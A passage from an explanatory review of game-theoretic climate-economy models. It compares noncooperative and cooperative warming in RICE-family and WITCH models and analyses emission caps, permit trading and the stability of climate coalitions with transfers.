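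The other difficulties are harder to avoid. If twelve regions each choose saving and abatement, a modeller must solve at least 24 equations at every sample state. Regions also hit limits, such as zero emissions, which create kinks in their decision rules that smooth polynomials fit badly. For a model with twelve regions and emission caps, an open-loop solution is a sensible compromise, but the number of states alone doesn't rule out a feedback solution.

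A practical reason for assuming open-loop play is not evidence that governments will keep to their plans. Cai and colleagues give three reasons to expect that regions won't revise their emission caps. Loosening a cap could bring penalties or damage a region's reputation, tightening it would mean selling fewer permits or buying more, and renegotiation is slow and rare. These reasons apply better to published caps than to the rest of an open-loop plan, because nobody announces saving rates or control rates for the next three centuries. Even the caps are less fixed than in the model, since countries are expected to strengthen their targets every five years under the Paris Agreement. Chen and Shi point out that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020.

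A modeller can estimate how much the open-loop assumption matters without solving the whole feedback game. The modeller adds a small amount of carbon to the open-loop solution at some later date and solves the open-loop game again from that date. For any one region, the resulting change in the other regions' emissions approximates their reaction. The modeller then multiplies this change by that region's social cost of carbon at the later date and compares the result with its social cost of carbon at the start.

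For North and South, one extra unit after the first period makes the other region emit 0.083 less. At a second-period social cost of 2.68, the avoided damage is worth 0.22, or 6% of the first-period social cost of 3.90. The exact feedback solution lowers the first-period carbon price by 4%, from 3.90 to 3.74, so the test gives the right order of magnitude. The test is less accurate with more periods because the reaction it measures is open-loop, and a modeller should repeat it for several dates.

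If the reaction amounts to only a few percent of the social cost, the open-loop solution is a good approximation to a feedback equilibrium with smooth, declining rules. The test can't detect the equilibria with tripwires, because a small change around the open-loop path doesn't show how regions would behave under a different set of rules. It also doesn't show whether fixed plans are adequate when news arrives. In a study of tipping points, or of governments that learn how sensitive the climate is, plans have to depend on what happens, even if the regions react only weakly to each other.

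## What the computed equilibria show

The gap between the noncooperative and cooperative runs varies widely between studies. Compared with the noncooperative run, cooperation lowers warming in 2100 by 0.13 degrees in the first RICE model and by 1.2 degrees in a 2021 version. The gap is larger in the 2021 version mainly because that version assumes much larger damage and a lower discount rate.

### The first results, from 1996

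The table compares Nordhaus and Yang's noncooperative and cooperative runs. Gains and reductions in warming are relative to no policy, and monetary values are in 1990 dollars.

| | Noncooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world emissions removed in 2000 | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Average carbon tax in 2000, dollars per ton of carbon | 0.24 | 6.19 |
| Reduction in warming by 2100, degrees | 0.086 | 0.22 |
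| Reduction in warming by 2200, degrees | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Discounted gain, billion dollars | 43 | 344 |

Burning a ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so even the cooperative tax is only 1.69 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, the unit most governments now use.

The noncooperative tax is a twenty-fifth of the cooperative tax, but the noncooperative control rate is about a quarter of the cooperative rate because the first tons of emissions cost almost nothing to cut. Regions acting alone achieve 39% of the cooperative reduction in warming by 2100. That is more than one would expect from the control rates in 2000, and Nordhaus and Yang do not explain why.

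Even the planner reduces warming in 2100 only from 3.06 to 2.84 degrees. Abatement is expensive in the model, so the best plan starts with small cuts, and the climate responds to them slowly. Without policy, emissions grow to 38 billion tons of carbon a year by 2100, and atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches twice its preindustrial level in 2065. Noncooperative cuts leave that date unchanged, and cooperation delays it by five years.

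When each region acts alone, the European Union sets the highest tax in 2000, at 86 cents per ton of carbon, followed by the United States at 65 cents. India's tax is 10 cents, and the tax in the group of 38 countries is one cent. No region's tax exceeds 2 dollars by the end of the century, when the cooperative tax is near 27 dollars. Nordhaus and Yang concluded that, outside the United States, Europe and Japan, a self-interested country should ignore global warming for the time being.

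### Why the United States does worse under cooperation

The regional gains are very uneven. These are in billions of 1990 dollars, relative to no policy:

| Region | Noncooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 3.6 | 46.3 |
| China | 8.7 | 39.4 |
| European Union | 7.9 | 28.5 |
| Former Soviet Union | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Rest of the world | 16.5 | 224.8 |

Every region gains in the noncooperative run, because each makes only the cuts that are worth their cost to that region and also benefits from the cuts made elsewhere. In the cooperative run, every region faces the same carbon price and pays for its own abatement. The United States emitted 17% of the world's carbon in 1990, so it pays a large part of the early cost, but most of the benefit comes decades later, when its share of the world economy is smaller. Japan is in the opposite position, with 14% of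 world output but only 4% of emissions.

The costs also come long before the benefits. Through 2050, cooperation reduces the discounted consumption of every region except Japan. The United States loses 12 billion dollars over that period, and the rest of the world loses almost 100 billion before it becomes the main beneficiary.

A version of the North and South game reproduces the American result. In each period, North suffers damage of $0.08S^2$ and South $0.02S^2$, instead of $0.05S^2$ each. Total damage at any given $S$ is the same as before, so the planner still has each region emit 4.24 and then 5.93. Acting alone, North emits 3.76 and then 5.71, and South emits 8.44 and then 8.93.

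| | No policy | Noncooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's payoff | −60.0 | 1.8 | 36.3 |
| South's payoff | 60.0 | 80.8 | 65.4 |
| Final carbon stock | 40.0 | 26.8 | 20.3 |

South does better under cooperation than with no policy at all, but it does best when each region acts alone, because North then makes most of the emissions cuts. When the regions move from acting alone to cooperating, North gains 34.5 and South loses 15.4, so North could compensate South and still be better off.

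The compensation would have been small in the 1996 model. Cooperation raises the world's gain by about 301 billion dollars, and the United States needs 2.1 billion to be as well off as in the noncooperative run. Nordhaus and Yang treat the run without transfers as equivalent to giving each region permits for its own efficient emissions, so a slightly larger allocation would compensate the United States. However, every proposal then under discussion for allocating emission rights was less favourable to the United States than such an allocation.

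### Why more equal countries abate less

Suppose damage and emissions are both proportional to output, and let $s_i$ be region $i$'s share of world output. If one more ton does damage worth $P$ to the whole world, region $i$ sets a tax of about $s_iP$. Weighting each region's tax by its emissions gives the average:

$$\text{average tax}=P\sum_i s_i^2$$

The sum of squares is largest when a few countries dominate. If one country produces half of world output and ten others produce 5% each, the average tax is 27.5% of $P$. If the eleven countries are equal in size, it is 9.1%. The average is higher in the first case because the large country has a strong reason to act and produces half of all emissions.

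Nordhaus and Yang measure this with a cooperation ratio, the noncooperative tax divided by the cooperative one. The ratio is between 10% and 15% for the United States and Europe and close to zero for the smallest countries. They expected it to fall slightly over the following four decades, as poorer economies caught up and the shares of the United States, Japan and Europe shrank. Economic convergence therefore worsens free-riding in these models, even if nothing changes in the climate or technology. They add that the predicted effort would also fall if China broke up, if European countries decided separately, or if the American states took over climate policy.

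### Warming in later models

The next table gives the warming in degrees above the preindustrial level. The years differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Study or model | Year | No policy | Noncooperative | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Yang | 2100 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.84 |
| RICE50+, 57 regions | 2100 | 3.65 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Aleshina and colleagues, original RICE | 2115 | – | over 3.0 | over 2.5 |
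| Aleshina and colleagues, with methane | 2115 | – | about 2.5 | about 1.3 |
| Chen and Shi | 2620 | – | about 6 | about 3 |

Chen and Shi report the widest gap, but it is for the last year of their model, after six centuries of different emissions. Six degrees of warming is also far outside the range for which economists have evidence on damage. If damage in Chen and Shi's model grows with the square of warming, India's loss of 1.55% of output at two degrees becomes 14% at six, and no observation supports that figure.

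In Chen and Shi's cooperative run, China, India, Africa, Russia, the rest of Eurasia and the other Asian countries reach full abatement soonest. They suggest this is because damage is high in Africa and India and abatement is cheap in China, Eurasia and Russia. Cheap abatement fits the planner's rule, but high local damage does not, because a planner counts the damage to every region when setting any one region's cuts. The welfare weights more likely explain the results for Africa and India. Each region has one constant weight, so the planner's carbon price rises fastest where consumption per person grows fastest.

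Methane traps far more heat per molecule than carbon dioxide but leaves the air much sooner, so cutting it slows warming quickly. When Aleshina and colleagues let regions control both gases, the gap between the two runs grew from roughly half a degree to 1.2 degrees. They explain this with a one-period game in which a region that ignores the damage it causes abroad cuts both gases too little. The gap grows further if the gases reinforce each other's effects.

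They write that including methane makes the noncooperative scenario look worse, but its warming falls from over 3.0 degrees to about 2.5. Only the gap between it and the cooperative result grows. The cooperative figure of 1.3 degrees is also very low, since the world had already warmed by about 1.2 degrees by 2020. The paper's abatement cost equation includes only the control rate for carbon dioxide. If methane cuts cost little or nothing in the model, both runs contain too much abatement, and the error is probably larger in the cooperative one.

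*Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* explores the uncertainty most fully. It solves RICE50+ for five scenarios of population and economic growth, four versions of the damage function, and a range of values for the discount rate and inequality aversion. The 10th to 90th percentile range for warming in 2100 is 2.1 to 4.2 degrees without cooperation and 1.5 to 2.3 degrees with it.

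Damage is much larger in RICE50+ than in earlier versions because warming reduces the growth of output and not just its level. The main version uses a relation between temperature and growth that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated from past data across countries. Growth is highest at an average temperature of about 13 degrees. With their coefficients, one degree of warming lowers growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year in a country that averages 25 degrees and raises it by about 0.5 points in one that averages 8. A country that loses 1.2 points a year is about 45% poorer after fifty years than it would have been. In Chen and Shi's damage function, by contrast, the share of output lost depends only on the current temperature.

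This function gives hot countries a strong reason to cut emissions even without cooperation. In the noncooperative run, India makes the deepest cuts among the large emitters, followed by China and the United States, with reductions of between 20% and 75% by 2050. World emissions stay roughly flat in that run, but approach zero by mid-century with cooperation.

Poor countries suffer large losses even under cooperation. In the cooperative run, the ratio of the income of the richest tenth of the world's population to that of the poorest tenth is 117% higher in 2100 than it would be without climate change. This ratio assigns everyone their country's average income. These figures depend on extrapolating growth effects measured over a few decades to a whole century. *Persistent inequality* acknowledges that this extrapolation may misrepresent how economies adapt, and it has to cap the damage to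 prevent extreme results in some small countries.

### Saving and capital

Studies of these games report much less about capital than about emissions. Chen and Shi plot saving rates only for the cooperative run and compare it with the Nash run only on control rates and temperature. Aleshina and colleagues report that the difference in net output between the runs is hard to see on a chart of total output, and that capital, investment and consumption follow the same trends.

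RICE50+ does not settle the question either, because its default version fixes saving rates in advance. Each region's rate moves in a straight line from its historical value to a common long-run value by 2200, so capital differs between runs only because output differs. When regions could choose their saving, emissions and warming were slightly lower. That version also needs a simpler approximation of the damage, so the two versions differ in more than how saving is set.

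A rough calculation shows why the differences are small when damage takes a share of output. If Chen and Shi's damage for India grows with the square of warming, India loses 3.5% of output at 3.0 degrees and 1.3% at 1.8 degrees, the two RICE50+ temperatures for 2100. With a capital share of 0.3 and the same required return, its long-run capital stock is about 3% smaller at the higher temperature. The planner's larger carbon charge on new capital offsets this by lowering the capital stock in the cooperative run, by about 3% in the earlier example of a region that bears a tenth of the world's damage. The charge applies from the start and the extra damage arrives later, so the cooperative run should have slightly less capital in the first decades and slightly more afterwards.

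*An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) models a game between a global north and a global south with logarithmic payoffs and damage that rises in proportion to the carbon stock. In the Nash equilibrium, the north consumes too much, and so does the south unless the technological gap between them is large. The game's open-loop equilibria are also feedback equilibria, so the overconsumption does not come from the regions' inability to commit.

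### What holds across the models

In every study that reports all three runs, warming is highest without policy, lower when regions act alone, and lowest under cooperation. This ordering follows almost automatically from the conditions for abatement, so we learn little about the real world from it, and the useful information is the size of the differences.

Large regions also make most of the emissions cuts in the noncooperative equilibrium, provided they lose a similar share of output from warming. A region's social cost of carbon is roughly the share of output it loses per ton multiplied by its output. The models differ on which large region cuts most because they assume different damage shares. Europe and the United States lead in the 1996 model, where damage shares differ fairly little between regions. India leads in RICE50+, where heat slows growth in warm countries, although its economy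 is much smaller than that of the United States.

Regions acting alone achieve 35% of the cooperative reduction in warming by 2100 in RICE50+, close to the 39% in the 1996 model. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two models differ in damage, discounting, abatement costs and number of players.

### What changes the size of the gap

Larger damage first widens the gap between the two runs and then narrows it. The symmetric game between North and South shows this when only the damage changes:

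| Damage per region in each period | Final stock, noncooperative | Final stock, cooperative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.005S^2$ | 38.10 | 36.38 | 1.72 |
| $0.05S^2$ | 26.83 | 20.34 | 6.49 |
| $0.5S^2$ | 7.27 | 4.14 | 3.13 |

Cooperation changes little when damage is tiny, because even a planner hardly cuts emissions, or when damage is very large, because each region cuts most of its emissions in its own interest. Emissions in this game depend only on the ratio of damage to abatement cost, so making abatement ten times cheaper has the same effect on them as making damage ten times larger. The first RICE model resembles the top row, and RICE50+ is nearer the middle.

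In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) find that the United States and the European Union would each gain from cutting over 80% of their emissions, even acting alone. This is roughly ten times the cut that conventional damage estimates imply. Those estimates use local temperatures, whereas Bilal and Känzig estimate damage from shocks to the global temperature and combine the result with a climate-economy model. They estimate that each ton emitted does 226 dollars of damage within the United States and 216 dollars within the European Union, and they compare these values with marginal abatement costs to find how much each would gain from cutting.

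The abatement formula used earlier gives a similar answer. If Chen and Shi's American backstop price of 1,051 dollars is per ton of carbon, it equals 287 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and with $\theta_2=2.6$ a domestic cost of 226 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide gives a control rate of 86%. With the same vulnerability and backstop price, a country with a hundredth of American output has a domestic cost of about 2 dollars and removes only about 5% of its emissions. High damage can therefore end free-riding by the largest economies while small ones free-ride almost as much as before.

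It is still unclear how reliable the new estimates are, because there is only one global temperature series to learn from, whereas local temperatures vary across many countries. The reliability of these estimates matters more for the noncooperative result than any improvement in the algorithm.

In RICE50+, the discount rate affects cooperative and noncooperative warming about equally, while growth scenarios and damage functions widen the range of noncooperative warming more than that of cooperative warming. Nordhaus and Yang found that lowering the rate of time preference from 3% to 1% a year quadrupled the cooperative carbon tax and almost doubled the control rate. They ran this test and their higher-damage test only on the cooperative solution, so their results do not show how either assumption changes the gap between the cooperative and noncooperative solutions.

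Gazzotti (2021), in *A multi-agent approach for climate change negotiations*, measured how much of the variation in RICE50+'s warming in 2100 is associated with each assumption. Whether regions cooperate matters far more than any other assumption. In the noncooperative runs, the growth scenario matters most, followed by the damage function and the discount rate. In the cooperative runs, the discount rate and inequality aversion matter more than growth or damage. A modeller who wants to narrow the range of noncooperative results should therefore start with forecasts of population and income.

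Uncertainty about the model can also shrink the gap. In the north-south game of *An integral transformation approach to differential games*, players who doubt their climate model act more cautiously, which partly insures them against bad outcomes and brings the Nash equilibrium closer to the planner's solution. The number of regions can also affect the gap, as in the RICE2020 comparison described earlier.

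### How close the equilibria come to actual policy

In 1996 Nordhaus and Yang considered their noncooperative prediction "quite on the mark" because the United States and the European Union made the largest, though still small, efforts while poor countries did almost nothing. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 followed the same pattern, with major cuts in rich countries and no immediate cuts in developing ones. They pointed out that this is the opposite of the efficient plan, in which China and the former Soviet Union remove the largest shares of their emissions. But a carbon tax of 65 cents is hard to tell apart from no tax, so the policies of the 1990s fit the no-policy run almost as well.

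*Persistent inequality* compares major economies' 2030 pledges under the Paris Agreement with the cooperative and noncooperative RICE50+ runs, and finds that most of the pledges are closer to the noncooperative range. Cooperation would require all of these economies to cut emissions more than they pledged. Gazzotti also concludes that current pledges mostly match what countries would do in their own interest.

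India and the European Union are the exceptions. India's conditional pledge is a cut of about 10%, which is smaller than the cut that would be in India's own interest under the model. Either the growth-based function overstates India's losses, or its government does not act on losses that are decades away.

The European pledge of at least 25% is closer to the cooperative level, partly because European Union member states set much of their climate policy together, while RICE50+ treats them as separate players that each count only their own damage. A noncooperative run with the European Union as one player would predict deeper European cuts, closer to the pledge.

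Carbon prices are another point of comparison, though a poor one. Bown and Clausing (2024) report that permits in China's emissions trading system cost less than 10 dollars a ton at the end of 2022, against estimates of 185 to 200 dollars for the global social cost of carbon. If China bears a sixth of the world's damage, each ton emitted costs it about 31 dollars at the lower estimate, more than three times the permit price. The system sets allowances per unit of output, so total allowances rise when production grows. The permit price also understates China's total effort because it leaves out other climate policies, such as support for renewable energy.

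Projected warming for the end of the century has fallen by nearly a degree from the 3.7 degrees that was likely before the Paris Agreement, and is now close to the 3.0 degrees in the noncooperative equilibrium of RICE50+. This match is weak evidence that governments behave as the model assumes, because the model's range of 2.1 to 4.2 degrees would fit many different policies, and some of the projected decline depends on pledges that governments have not yet carried out. Governments also cut emissions for reasons that these models leave out, including cleaner air, energy security and support for domestic industry. A country can therefore match its noncooperative control rate without having weighed the damage from its own carbon.

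## Emission caps, permit trading and coalitions in the game

Governments have pledged emission cuts under the Paris Agreement, and some of them act as groups. Modellers can represent a pledge as a limit on a region's emissions, and a group as a single player that maximises its members' joint welfare. The players still fix their whole plans at the start.

### Pledges as emission caps

Cai and colleagues give each of their twelve regions a cap on its emissions in every year. They drew a straight line from each country's 2030 target to net zero emissions in the year it has promised to reach them, then added up the results for the countries in each region. A country without a target got the same percentage cut as the most populous country in its region. A region may exceed its cap if it buys permits from a region that stays below its own.

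Until 2025 the caps add up to more than the regions want to emit, so the permit price is zero. It then climbs to 845 dollars per ton of carbon (230 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide) in 2050 and 2,059 dollars per ton of carbon in 2069. World emissions reach zero by 2070. The United States, the European Union, India and the other high-income countries buy permits, mostly from China, Russia and the rest of Eurasia.

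Cai and colleagues also tried caps that reach zero in the same year everywhere:

| Year of net zero emissions | Permit price in 2049 or 2050, dollars per ton of carbon | Warming by 2100, degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 in every region | 1,539 | 1.62 |
| 2050 to 2070, as pledged | 845 | 1.7 |
| 2070 in every region | 514 | 1.80 |
| 2090 in every region | 335 | 1.98 |

The caps almost entirely determine these temperatures. In this model, a billion tons of carbon adds 0.0021 degrees. If emissions fell in a straight line from the 2020 caps of 12.3 billion tons to zero in 2050, they would total 185 billion tons and add 0.39 degrees to the 1.2 degrees of 2020. The resulting 1.6 degrees is close to the first row. When Cai and colleagues replaced their damage estimates with two other sets, warming did not change. The figure of 1.7 degrees is therefore an estimate of what the pledges would achieve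 if governments kept them, not of what self-interested governments would do.

Even the strictest caps miss the Paris Agreement's goal of 1.5 degrees. The 0.3 degrees of warming remaining before that limit allow about 143 billion tons of emissions, which is less than twelve years of emissions at the 2020 caps.

### The best carbon tax when permits trade

Let $\bar E_i$ be region $i$'s cap in one year, $m$ the permit price, and $E_i^{0}$ what the region would emit without abatement. The region chooses its emissions $E_i$ to minimise

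$$D_i\Big(\sum_j E_j\Big)+m\,(E_i-\bar E_i)+\int_{E_i}^{E_i^{0}}\mathrm{MAC}_i(E)\,dE$$

The first term is the present value of the region's climate damage. The second is what it pays for permits, which is negative if it sells them, and the third is its total abatement cost. The region takes the permit price and the other regions' emissions as given.

One more ton of emissions costs the region its own social cost of carbon and the price of a permit, and saves it the marginal abatement cost. At the best plan these balance:

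$$\mathrm{MAC}_i=m+\mathrm{SCC}_i$$

Firms pay for permits and for any carbon tax $\tau_i$, but they ignore climate damage. They cut emissions until $\mathrm{MAC}_i=m+\tau_i$. The government gets the emissions it wants if it sets

$$\tau_i=\mathrm{SCC}_i=\mathrm{MAC}_i-m$$

Earlier studies of permit trading usually assumed that every region's marginal abatement cost equals the permit price. Cai and colleagues show that this is true only if governments ignore climate damage in their own regions. If the caps were so loose that no region had to cut emissions, permits would be free and untaxed firms would not abate. Each region would still want to make the cuts it makes in the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

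The rule holds only while a region still has emissions to cut. It also gives Russia, which gains from warming in this model, a negative tax, in effect a subsidy for emitting. Cai and colleagues' general formula rounds negative taxes up to zero. At a zero tax, Russian firms would cut emissions by more than their government wants.

### What trading does to total emissions

Until 2043, world emissions in Cai and colleagues' results are slightly higher with trading than without it because the early caps are loose. A one-period game between North and South shows how this happens. Each region gains $10e-e^2/2$ from emitting $e$, so its marginal abatement cost is $10-e$. Each unit of carbon causes damage of 3 in North and 1 in South. Without caps, North emits 7 and South emits 9.

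If North has a cap of 4 and South a cap of 10, and they can't trade, North emits 4 and South still emits 9, so one unit of South's allowance goes unused. If they can trade, the conditions $10-e_N=m+3$ and $10-e_S=m+1$ hold, and total emissions rise from 13 to the sum of the caps, 14. The permit price $m$ is 1, North emits 6 and South emits 8. Total emissions rise because South sells two permits but cuts its emissions by only one unit. Trading raises North's payoff from −7 to −2 but lowers South's from 36.5 to 36, because the 2 South earns from its permits doesn't cover its losses from the extra carbon and its own cut.

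Some regions in the twelve-region model also lose from trading for this reason. To isolate the gain from cheaper abatement, Cai and colleagues reset the caps to what each region would emit without trading and ran the model again. World emissions were then the same with and without trading, and every region gained from trading. The gains ranged from the equivalent of 0.1% of 2020 consumption per person in Japan to 2.4% in India.

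The same small game shows a problem with the tax rule when caps are tight. Suppose each region has a cap of 5. If neither region has a tax, both emit 5 and a permit costs 5. If each sets the tax given by the rule, 3 in North and 1 in South, the permit price falls to 3, North emits 4 and South emits 6. The total is still 10, so North's tax only moves a unit of emissions to South. Total abatement costs rise from 25 to 26, and North's payoff falls by 2.5. If North dropped its tax while South kept its own, North would gain 2.6.

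The rule fails here because each region takes the others' emissions as given, even though every permit it sells lets another region emit one more ton. In Cai and colleagues' main scenario, the sum of the caps limits world emissions from 2025 until they reach zero, and during those years no region's tax can lower the total. The results under different damage estimates support this, since the permit price in 2069 changed from 2,059 to about 2,290 dollars but the temperature stayed the same. Cai and colleagues recommend that every region combine a tax with permit trading, which is sound advice while permits are plentiful but much weaker once the caps bind. A government could still lower world emissions by cancelling permits instead of selling them, but this is worthwhile for it only if its social cost of carbon exceeds the permit price. The United States would not meet that condition in 2050,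 when its social cost of carbon is 236 dollars and the permit price is 845 dollars.

### When only some regions cooperate

Caps set emissions from outside the game. Cooperation can also come from inside it, if some regions agree to plan together. Eyckmans and Tulkens treat such a coalition as one player. It takes the outsiders' plans as given, and each outsider takes everyone else's plans as given. If $S$ is the set of members and a dollar counts the same in each of them, the conditions for abatement are

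$$\mathrm{MAC}_i=\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{SCC}_j\ \text{ for members},\qquad \mathrm{MAC}_i=\mathrm{SCC}_i\ \text{ for outsiders}$$

A coalition of one region gives the ordinary open-loop equilibrium, and a coalition of all regions gives the cooperative solution. A modeller can compute every case in between by iterated best response, solving the coalition's joint problem instead of its members' separate problems.

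For an example, add a third identical region, East, to the two-period game with damage in both periods.

| Who cooperates | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Final carbon stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10.1 | 34.7 |
| North and South | 12.8 | 45.9 | 27.3 |
| All three | 32.2 | – | 19.3 |

When North and South cooperate, they emit 9.3 units less over the two periods than they would acting separately. East emits 1.9 units more, offsetting about a fifth of their cut. East also does far better than the two regions that cut emissions.

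Economists use several tests to judge whether a coalition could last:

- A coalition is **profitable** if every member does better than it would if nobody cooperated. Both coalitions in the table pass.
- It is **internally stable** if no member would gain by leaving while the others continue to cooperate. North and South pass, because a member that left would get 10.1 instead of 12.8. The coalition of all three fails, because a member that left would get 45.9 instead of 32.2.
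- It is **externally stable** if no outsider would gain by joining. North and South pass this test too, since East would drop from 45.9 to 32.2.
- It is **potentially internally stable** if its members together earn enough to pay each one what it would get by leaving. Three regions would need 137.6 and have only 96.5.
- An agreement among all regions is in the **core** if no group of regions could do better by leaving together. The version of this test used in climate games assumes that when a group leaves, the remaining regions stop cooperating with each other.

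The full coalition in the example is in the core although it is not internally stable. Under the core test, a region that leaves alone expects 10.1, because it assumes that its departure ends all cooperation. A pair that leaves expects 25.7 in total, compared with 64.3 inside the agreement. Studies of climate coalitions disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what a departing region expects the others to do.

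### Paying regions to take part

Even under the more optimistic core test, full cooperation in RICE needs side payments. In Eyckmans and Tulkens's version, it makes the United States, China and the former Soviet Union worse off than the open-loop equilibrium does. They therefore simulated a transfer scheme proposed by Germain, Toint and Tulkens. Write $Z_i^{N}$ for region $i$'s discounted consumption in the open-loop equilibrium and $Z_i^{*}$ for its consumption under cooperation. The region receives

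$$\Psi_i=(Z_i^{N}-Z_i^{*})+s_i\sum_j\,(Z_j^{*}-Z_j^{N})$$

The first part returns every region to what it had without cooperation. The second divides the world's gain from cooperation, 4,198 billion dollars, according to the shares $s_i$. Each share is the region's fraction of the world's discounted marginal damage, so regions that suffer more from warming get more. The amounts below are in billions of 1990 dollars, relative to the open-loop equilibrium.

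| Region | Cooperation without transfers | Transfer received | Cooperation with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −14 | 248 | 234 |
| Japan | 114 | 14 | 128 |
| European Union | 276 | 57 | 333 |
| China | −934 | 1,304 | 370 |
| Former Soviet Union | −340 | 412 | 72 |
| Rest of the world | 5,096 | −2,035 | 3,061 |

This scheme is guaranteed to put the agreement in the core only if damage rises in proportion to temperature. In this version of RICE, damage rises with the cube of temperature, so Eyckmans and Tulkens computed the equilibrium for every possible coalition of the six regions. Every coalition does better under the agreement with transfers than on its own. The coalition of all regions except Japan gains the least, only 0.04%. Without transfers, the coalition that roughly matches the countries with targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would lose slightly by moving to full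 cooperation.

The scheme has two practical weaknesses. The first is that the rest of the world, which includes most poor countries, pays for everyone else's participation because it gains most from a cooler climate. Eyckmans and Tulkens reply that it still ends up better off than without an agreement. The second and harder problem is that world consumption is lower under cooperation than in the open-loop equilibrium until 2100, and all of the net gain comes later. Countries can't borrow against benefits that are a century away, so the transfers have to come out of consumption that the agreement has already reduced.

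### Coalitions in WITCH

The internal stability test gives more pessimistic results. *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, 2011) applies it to the twelve-region WITCH model, in which every region or coalition plays an open-loop game. The paper focuses on seven large coalitions that could in principle limit greenhouse gas concentrations to 550–600 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2100.

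With high damage and a 0.1% discount rate on utility, only the coalition of all regions gets below 550, reaching 546. If Africa alone stays out, the figure rises to 603. Africa suffers heavily from warming, so without it the other regions ignore a large part of the damage when they set their cuts. Africa's own emissions are also much higher than under full cooperation.

No transfer scheme can hold the full coalition together in this case. Its gain from cooperation is 477 trillion dollars through 2100, but paying every region what it would get by free-riding would cost 680 trillion. The coalition without Africa falls short by about 2% of its discounted consumption gain. Five smaller coalitions could afford the payments, and they would keep concentrations near 600 parts per million.

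| Discount rate on utility | Gain from full cooperation, trillion dollars | Total gain from free-riding, trillion dollars | Concentration in 2100, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 477 | 680 | 546 |
| 3% | 133 | 35 | about 670 |

At the higher discount rate, a full agreement is affordable but achieves much less. Scott Barrett described this pattern in 1994. The more a full agreement would achieve, the more each country gains by staying out while the others cut emissions.

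Which regions want to leave the coalition depends on the planner's welfare weights. With Negishi weights, the Middle East and North Africa, China, the rest of Africa and the non-EU countries of eastern Europe gain most from free-riding. With weights proportional to population, the coalition shifts effort towards rich regions, and Africa becomes the only region that would not want to leave. Bosetti and colleagues also estimate that rich countries could buy everyone else's participation for 3% of their discounted consumption. A purely self-interested government would not pay that, but the figure is a useful measure of the generosity a full agreement would need.

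### An agreement that a fuel exporter would block

Eyckmans and Tulkens's optimistic result also depends on leaving trade out of the model. Kersting, Duscha and Weitzel (2017), in *Cooperation on Climate Change under Economic Linkages*, repeated the core test with eight regions that trade fossil fuels and other goods. When many regions cut emissions at once, fuel prices fall, and fuel exporters lose income whether or not they cut their own emissions.

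One way to test a global agreement's stability is to add up, for every possible division of the regions into groups, what each group could secure if every region outside it acted alone. If the total for some division exceeds the total under the global agreement, the agreement can't give every group at least what it could secure for itself. The core is then empty, and no set of transfers can make the agreement stable.

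| Damage from warming | Gain from global cooperation, trillion dollars | How much the best division beats it | Divisions that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the RICE estimate | 13.0 | 5.1 | 80 |
| RICE estimate of 2010 | 44.9 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Twice the RICE estimate | 95.4 | – | 0 |

With the RICE estimate, Japan and the region of Australia and New Zealand stay out of the best division. Australia exports coal, and its region suffers little from warming, so the others would have to compensate the region heavily and would get little in return because it emits so little. Japan also suffers little damage and would rather avoid the effort. When Kersting and colleagues removed the effects of one region's cuts on other economies, the core was no longer empty in any of the three cases, which confirms that trade causes the result.

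With the RICE estimate, the margin is only about 2% of the gain from cooperation. It also depends on the core test's assumption that one region's refusal stops all cooperation. Australia and New Zealand refuse because they expect this to keep fuel prices up. If the other seven regions went ahead anyway, coal prices would fall and the refusal would protect little of their income. But the model may understate the problem, because it groups Russia with the Middle East and North Africa, where damage is high. Russia on its own might also block an agreement.

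### Countries that look ahead and coalitions that shrink

Both stability tests rest on crude assumptions about how the other members react to a departure: either they carry on as before or they all give up. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022) instead assume that countries work out which coalitions would form after a departure, ruling out any that would themselves break up. Large coalitions then survive in their calibrated model, because leaving is less attractive when it sets off further departures, and several coalitions can coexist. Some agreements still fail. In the three-region example, East still gains by leaving because North and South would then rather stay together than break up.

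Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, let coalition membership change as the planet warms. Their twelve regions follow feedback rules, so emissions depend on the current temperature. Warming above a threshold can trigger a tipping event, a sudden and permanent loss. Coalition members share technology that raises their output. At each temperature, Zhu and colleagues search for coalitions that are internally and externally stable.

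When full sharing would raise output benefits by 1%, a coalition of nine regions forms in 2020 and begins to lose members in 2026. Warming raises the benefit of free-riding faster than it raises the benefit of cooperation. If a tipping event happens in 2050, all twelve regions join at once, but the region of other Asian countries leaves in 2054 and the Middle East in 2095. Before the event, while tipping is only a threat, coalitions are no larger, and often smaller, than in a model without tipping.

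Zhu and colleagues prefer technology sharing to sanctions against outsiders. The two are equally effective in theory when all regions are alike, but in the simulations technology sharing keeps larger coalitions together for longer. Some of this advantage is built into the model, where sharing raises members' output without reducing anyone else's, whereas sanctions destroy some output. Sharing also makes emitting more valuable to members. For the same damage, a member with a 5% output boost cuts its emissions about 5% less than it otherwise would, so any benefit to the climate has to come from the additional members.

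Each region in this model also values membership as if the current coalition would last forever, although in the results it changes within a few years. Regions that foresaw the departures would value membership differently, so the predicted departure dates are less reliable than the coalition's general tendency to shrink.

### Research as a second shared benefit

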